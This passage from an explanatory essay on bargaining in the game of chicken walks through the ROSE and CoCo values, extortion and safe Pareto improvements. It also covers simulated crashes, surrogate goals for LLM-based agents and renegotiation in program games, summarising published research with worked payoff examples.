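A commenter on the post questioned dismissing a threat because nobody would want to carry it out once the talks had failed, since updateless agents reject that reasoning. If a policy of going straight when bargaining breaks down leads to the best results, an updateless driver should adopt it, and the threat is then real.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to use what actually happens when bargaining fails as the baseline. This would make the baseline a matter of fact, but players who reach an agreement never find out what would have happened otherwise. The commenter proposed relying on cases where bargaining had failed, but in chicken such a failure can be a crash, which limits how often the same drivers can be observed again.

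### Taking turns with the initiative

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". Like the CoCo value, it assumes that players can pay each other. The main change is that nobody picks a move in order to hurt the other player. For two players, the construction goes as follows:

1. Give A the initiative. A commits to a move, and B will make whatever reply is best for B.
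2. A can pay B just enough to make the reply with the highest joint total instead. A therefore collects that total minus what B would have got from B's own best reply. A picks the move that makes this amount as large as possible.
3. B now makes a counter-offer. If A will help to reach the best joint outcome in the whole game, B will make sure that A still gets the amount from step 2, and B keeps the rest.
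4. Give B the initiative and repeat the steps with the roles reversed.
5. Average the two results.

In standard chicken, A uses the initiative to Dare. B's best reply is to Swerve for −1, which already produces the highest joint total, 4. A therefore gets 4 − (−1) = 5 and B gets −1. When B has the initiative, the payoffs are reversed, so the average over the two cases is (2, 2).

Nothing in this calculation uses the cost of a crash, provided that both drivers would rather Swerve than crash. If a crash costs A 106, the ROSE value is still (2, 2). Some other changes to chicken show how it differs from the CoCo value:

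| Change to standard chicken | CoCo value (A, B) | ROSE value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A crash costs A 106 | −1, 5 | 2, 2 |
| B gets a button that costs A 1,000 and B nothing | −498, 502 | 2, 2 |
| A cannot Swerve | 2, 2 | 5, −1 |

The third row illustrates the resistance to threats that Diffractor proved. Suppose B has the initiative and combines Daring with pressing the button. The joint total and the payoff from A's best reply both fall by 1,000, so the difference between them, which B collects, is still 5. The button gives no advantage in negotiations, so nobody has a reason to build one.

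In the last row, A throws out the steering wheel before the talks begin. A can then only Dare, and B's best reply is to Swerve, regardless of who has the initiative, so A gets 5 instead of 2. B has the same incentive, and if both throw out their steering wheels, they must crash. The ROSE value therefore restores the motive for a commitment race that the CoCo value removes.

The ROSE value can also seem to give too little to people who make no threats. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which one player can sacrifice $1 to bring the other $3. Under the CoCo value, the second player pays $2, so each ends up $1 ahead. Under the ROSE value, the second player pays just enough to cover the $1 sacrifice and keeps almost all of the $2 gain. The first player could have held out for more, but the ROSE value gives no weight to a refusal that would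 leave the first player no better off. A commenter complained that, under this rule, a baker who had already baked the bread would have to sell it for a cent.

### Threats that spare a victim who gives in

The button hurts A equally whatever A does. Diffractor concedes that the ROSE value gives less protection against a conditional threat, which ruins every option the victim has except surrender. A player who moves first can commit to such a threat, and the victim's best reply is then to surrender.

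As a simple test of the ROSE value, consider an extortion game in which the extortionist can commit to demanding 10 and punishing any refusal. When he has the initiative, he makes this commitment and the target pays him 10. When she has the initiative, she commits to refusing, so his best reply is to leave her alone, and both get 0. The ROSE value is the average of these two outcomes, so the target loses 5 and the extortionist gains 5.

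The CoCo value is worse for her. In the game for relative advantage, he commits to punish and she does best by paying, so he gets the full 10. The ROSE value halves the ransom, and he can't increase his share by making the punishment more severe. But a target with a successful refusal policy would have paid nothing, so neither formula reproduces the advice to refuse extortion in the one case where that advice was clear.

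Daring in chicken also works like a conditional threat, since the other driver can avoid a crash by giving way. The ROSE value doesn't discount this threat, and gives (2, 2) only because each driver gets to make it half the time.

A bargaining solution gives an arbitrator a sensible way to divide the gains, but it doesn't settle which driver has the initiative. Diffractor notes that two drivers who both refuse to give in to threats would each claim the initiative and crash.

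## Making the crash cheaper without deciding who is the threatener

Two drivers who both claim the initiative would still prefer a less damaging crash, and they can agree on that while each still believes the other is the threatener.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formally defines this kind of agreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how players play a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. In the paper, the players have representatives play for them and may change the representatives' instructions. New instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to get at least as much as they would have if the representatives had played the original game. The players don't need to estimate how the representatives would have played it.

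In one example, two countries want the same desert, where geologists have found oil. Each country appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is always the better choice, so by default both commissions arm, and if both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The two parliaments can instead forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as being as bad as war. The commissions then face the same problem under different labels, so they should demand the desert in the same cases, but when both do, the result is a harmless clash instead of a war. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

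### Replacing the crash

Suppose A and B write down their moves and hand them to a referee before they start driving. Each writes the move they would have made on the road. If both wrote Dare, the referee keeps the cars parked and each driver takes a penalty of 10. Otherwise they carry out the moves they wrote.

If the chance that both would have Dared is *q*, crashes used to cost each driver 100*q* on average and now cost 10*q*. Each gains 90*q*, whoever was in the right:

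| How the drivers choose | Chance of a crash | Average payoffs, real crash | Average payoffs, simulated crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Dare | 100% | −100, −100 | −10, −10 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.23% | −0.05, −0.05 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| A Dares, B Swerves | 0% | 5, −1 | 5, −1 |

The drivers don't have to agree about *q*. An agent that gives its opponent a 2% chance of Daring expects 2.9 from Daring itself, so it turns down a coin toss worth 2. But it should accept the simulated crash, which raises the 2.9 to 4.7. If its opponent reasons the same way, both Dare, and each ends up 90 better off than in a real crash.

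DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes a version for armed rivals. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

### The temptation to Dare more often

The gain of 90*q* depends on the drivers writing down what they would have done on the road. If they instead treat the new arrangement as an ordinary game in which a crash has a payoff of −10, a driver should Dare unless the other is more than 5/14 (about 36%) likely to Dare, up from 4.8% with real crashes. In the new mixed equilibrium, both Dare in about one game in eight, and each averages −0.36, which is worse than the −0.05 they averaged with real crashes.

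One driver can also exploit the other. If B keeps Daring 4.8% of the time and A now always Dares, A averages about 4.3 and B about −1.4, which is worse for B than having no agreement. Clippy stayed out of the stepwise scheme because it feared this kind of exploitation, and B has good reason to stay out too unless A commits to bargain as before.

The two parliaments dealt with this by making their commissions fear the harmless clash as much as a war. A driver could likewise send a representative who considers the forfeit of 10 as bad as a real crash. The representative then has no reason to Dare more often, while the driver loses only a tenth as much as in a real crash.

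### Surrogate goals

The same idea is useful against ordinary extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. A surrogate goal is something an agent's owner doesn't care about but has the agent protect as if it mattered, so that threats target it. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares it to a honeypot.

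*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

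In the extortion game, suppose the target's agent refuses a quarter of the time and the threatener always punishes refusal. The target then averages −20. With a surrogate goal, the agent still pays three times in four, but the punishment no longer hurts the target, who averages −7.5. The threatener averages 6.25 either way. Unlike a refusal policy, a surrogate goal preserves the threatener's reason to make the demand and removes only the harm to the target. Oesterheld and colleagues count it as an advantage that the scheme doesn't harm Alice, the threatener, and that nobody has to judge whether she should have made the threat.

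If the agent treats the two threats alike, Alice has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. The agent could give in slightly less often to threats against what Bob really values, but it is hard to set how much less, because that depends on the downsides of each threat for Alice. Baumann (2019) points out in *Surrogate goals and private information* that Alice may know these downsides when Bob doesn't, for instance because other people would react differently to the two threats.

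Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether agents built on language models would respond to surrogate threats as they do to ordinary ones. Telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it further or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, separate requests have the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and respond to the translation alone. The separation matters because a model that knows no real harm will follow may be less inclined to give in, just as the driver would be tempted to Dare more often.

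In chicken, both drivers would need a surrogate goal. The instruction to dread an unarmed clash roughly gives each of them one.

### Promises that others can check

An agent's goals are hard to verify, especially if the agent is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises whose breach other people could detect by watching the game.

The players could play a token game. They first promise to carry out a particular outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, for each combination of moves, and then reveal their moves on slips of paper. To ensure that they play the token game as they would have played the original, each player's payoffs may differ from the original ones only by a change of scale and an added constant.

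In plain chicken no token game can help. The outcomes (5, −1) and (−1, 5) are already efficient, meaning that neither player can gain unless the other loses, so their payoffs must be the same in the token versions. A's 5 therefore stays 5, and A's −1 stays −1. If rescaling A's payoffs and adding a constant leaves two different numbers unchanged, it leaves every number unchanged, so the crash still means a loss of 100.

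The players can do more if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can then promise a replacement for each default outcome, as in the referee's scheme, and a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever some possible default outcome is inefficient, as a crash is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld admit that the ability to reveal defaults is a strong assumption. It might hold for a player who was going to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper, but few people in a standoff have defaults so easy to inspect.

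### Selling the crash to an outsider

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way to manage without revealed defaults if the players can turn their payoffs into money and trade with somebody outside the game. With the standard payoffs, it would work like this:

1. The drivers write their moves on slips, but on the road A always Dares and B always Swerves, for a total of 4.
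2. They make payments so that each ends up with the payoff for the moves on the slips. An outsider receives whatever is left: 204 if both wrote Dare, 4 if both wrote Swerve, and nothing otherwise.
3. Before the game, they sell the right to these payments and split the price.

An outsider who expects the mixed equilibrium should pay up to about 4.10 for that right. If the drivers get the full price, each averages exactly 2, the same as with a fair coin toss. A driver who writes Dare still loses 100 if the other driver also writes Dare, so neither has a reason to Dare more often.

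The drivers must not commit to a strategy before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to crash. The outsider must have no influence over them, and they must not learn the price until they have played, since it might change what they expect of each other. The drivers must also be able to pay. Two drivers who always Dare would still end on about −98 each if the outsider had expected the mixed equilibrium, so the scheme compensates them for the risk of a crash without making the crash itself much less bad.

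### A floor of −1

Drivers who agree to replace the crash still have to choose the replacement. Both would prefer (−10, −10), (0, 0), (5, −1) or (−1, 5) to a crash, but A likes (5, −1) best and B likes (−1, 5) best. If each insists on their favourite, they are playing chicken again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains a default program. If the two defaults would produce an inefficient outcome, each program lists the improvements it is written to accept, and the programs carry out one that is on both lists. If no improvement is on both lists, the programs follow their defaults.

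After a crash in chicken, A can safely list every outcome that gives B −1 and gives A anything from −1 to 5. B can make the corresponding list. The only outcome on both lists is −1 each. The drivers could get this on average from a lottery with a 99% chance that both Swerve and a 1% chance that they crash. A risks little by offering this outcome, because it gives B no more than yielding would have.

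DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players who maximise their expected payoffs lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate at least this far. Each player is then guaranteed the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is −1 in chicken. The players' beliefs about each other may be wrong, as long as they meet these conditions:

- Each is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. A program that doesn't renegotiate with it must treat it exactly as it would have treated its default.
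- Each is certain that adding the safe outcomes to its own list won't lead the other to change its list in a harmful way.
- When two programs seem equally good, each prefers the one that is more willing to renegotiate.

The players also choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the players may have beliefs under which they do no better than this floor.

Beliefs about punishment matter a great deal in chicken. If drivers could count on −1 after a crash, a driver would get 5 by Daring and 0 by Swerving when the other Swerved, and −1 either way when the other Dared. Daring would never be worse than Swerving, but if both Dared, each would get −1 instead of the 0 they get when both Swerve. DiGiovanni acknowledges a related flaw in the published method, which offers the fallback unconditionally and so gives an opponent little to lose by bargaining harder. He expects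 a conditional offer to solve this but has not confirmed it formally.

### What "as before" means

DiGiovanni's agenda distinguishes two ways of making "bargain as before" precise:

- **Participation independence:** A makes the same demands as if B had not joined the scheme.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** A makes the same demands as if A had known beforehand that B would not join.

Suppose A expects B to accept simulated crashes, and so decides to Dare whether or not B accepts them. If A had known B would refuse, A would have Swerved. A meets the condition of participation independence, so B loses nothing by accepting. But A is more aggressive than it would have been if nobody had thought of simulated crashes, and if B refuses and Dares, the crash is real. DiGiovanni finds the argument for participation independence simple, but he thinks it is unclear whether agents also need foreknowledge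 independence.

Verification is another open problem, since B has to know how A's program would have responded if B had submitted a different program. A surrogate goal might avoid this, because B could check that A's representative has the goal and leave the bargaining to it. But A would probably need to adopt the goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise A would have set its demands while it had nothing to lose from threats against the surrogate goal.

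The existing proofs also assume that the players commit simultaneously, and DiGiovanni asks what happens if one can move first and influence the other. An agent that has already bound itself to a real crash, perhaps before it knew of its opponent's commitment, may be unable to switch to a simulated one. AI developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding a system to change its values without human approval, which it couldn't get if a war had left no humans to give it.

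A player may not choose a scheme even if it beats the default. In the desert example, the new instructions are better for both countries than telling the commissions to play the original game. But a parliament might prefer a third instruction, such as always demanding the desert. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni suggests closing it with changes that improve on whatever strategies the players might have started with, as renegotiation is meant to do.

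### A default that blames nobody

Simulated crashes and renegotiation both rely on a baseline, which is a prediction of what each driver would have done without the scheme. Possession, custom and fair division were instead supposed to establish what each driver was entitled to. The drivers want opposite rulings on entitlement, because if the lane is A's, it isn't B's. But "A would have Dared" and "B would have Dared" can both be true, and the drivers gain most from a simulated crash when both are. Each driver can accept both predictions and still regard the other as the threatener.

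The prediction is still hard to check. A driver who would have Swerved can write Dare and claim that this was always the plan.

An honest default can also preserve an unfair result. If B has bullied A for so long that A always Swerves, there are no crashes to replace, so A keeps getting −1 and B 5.
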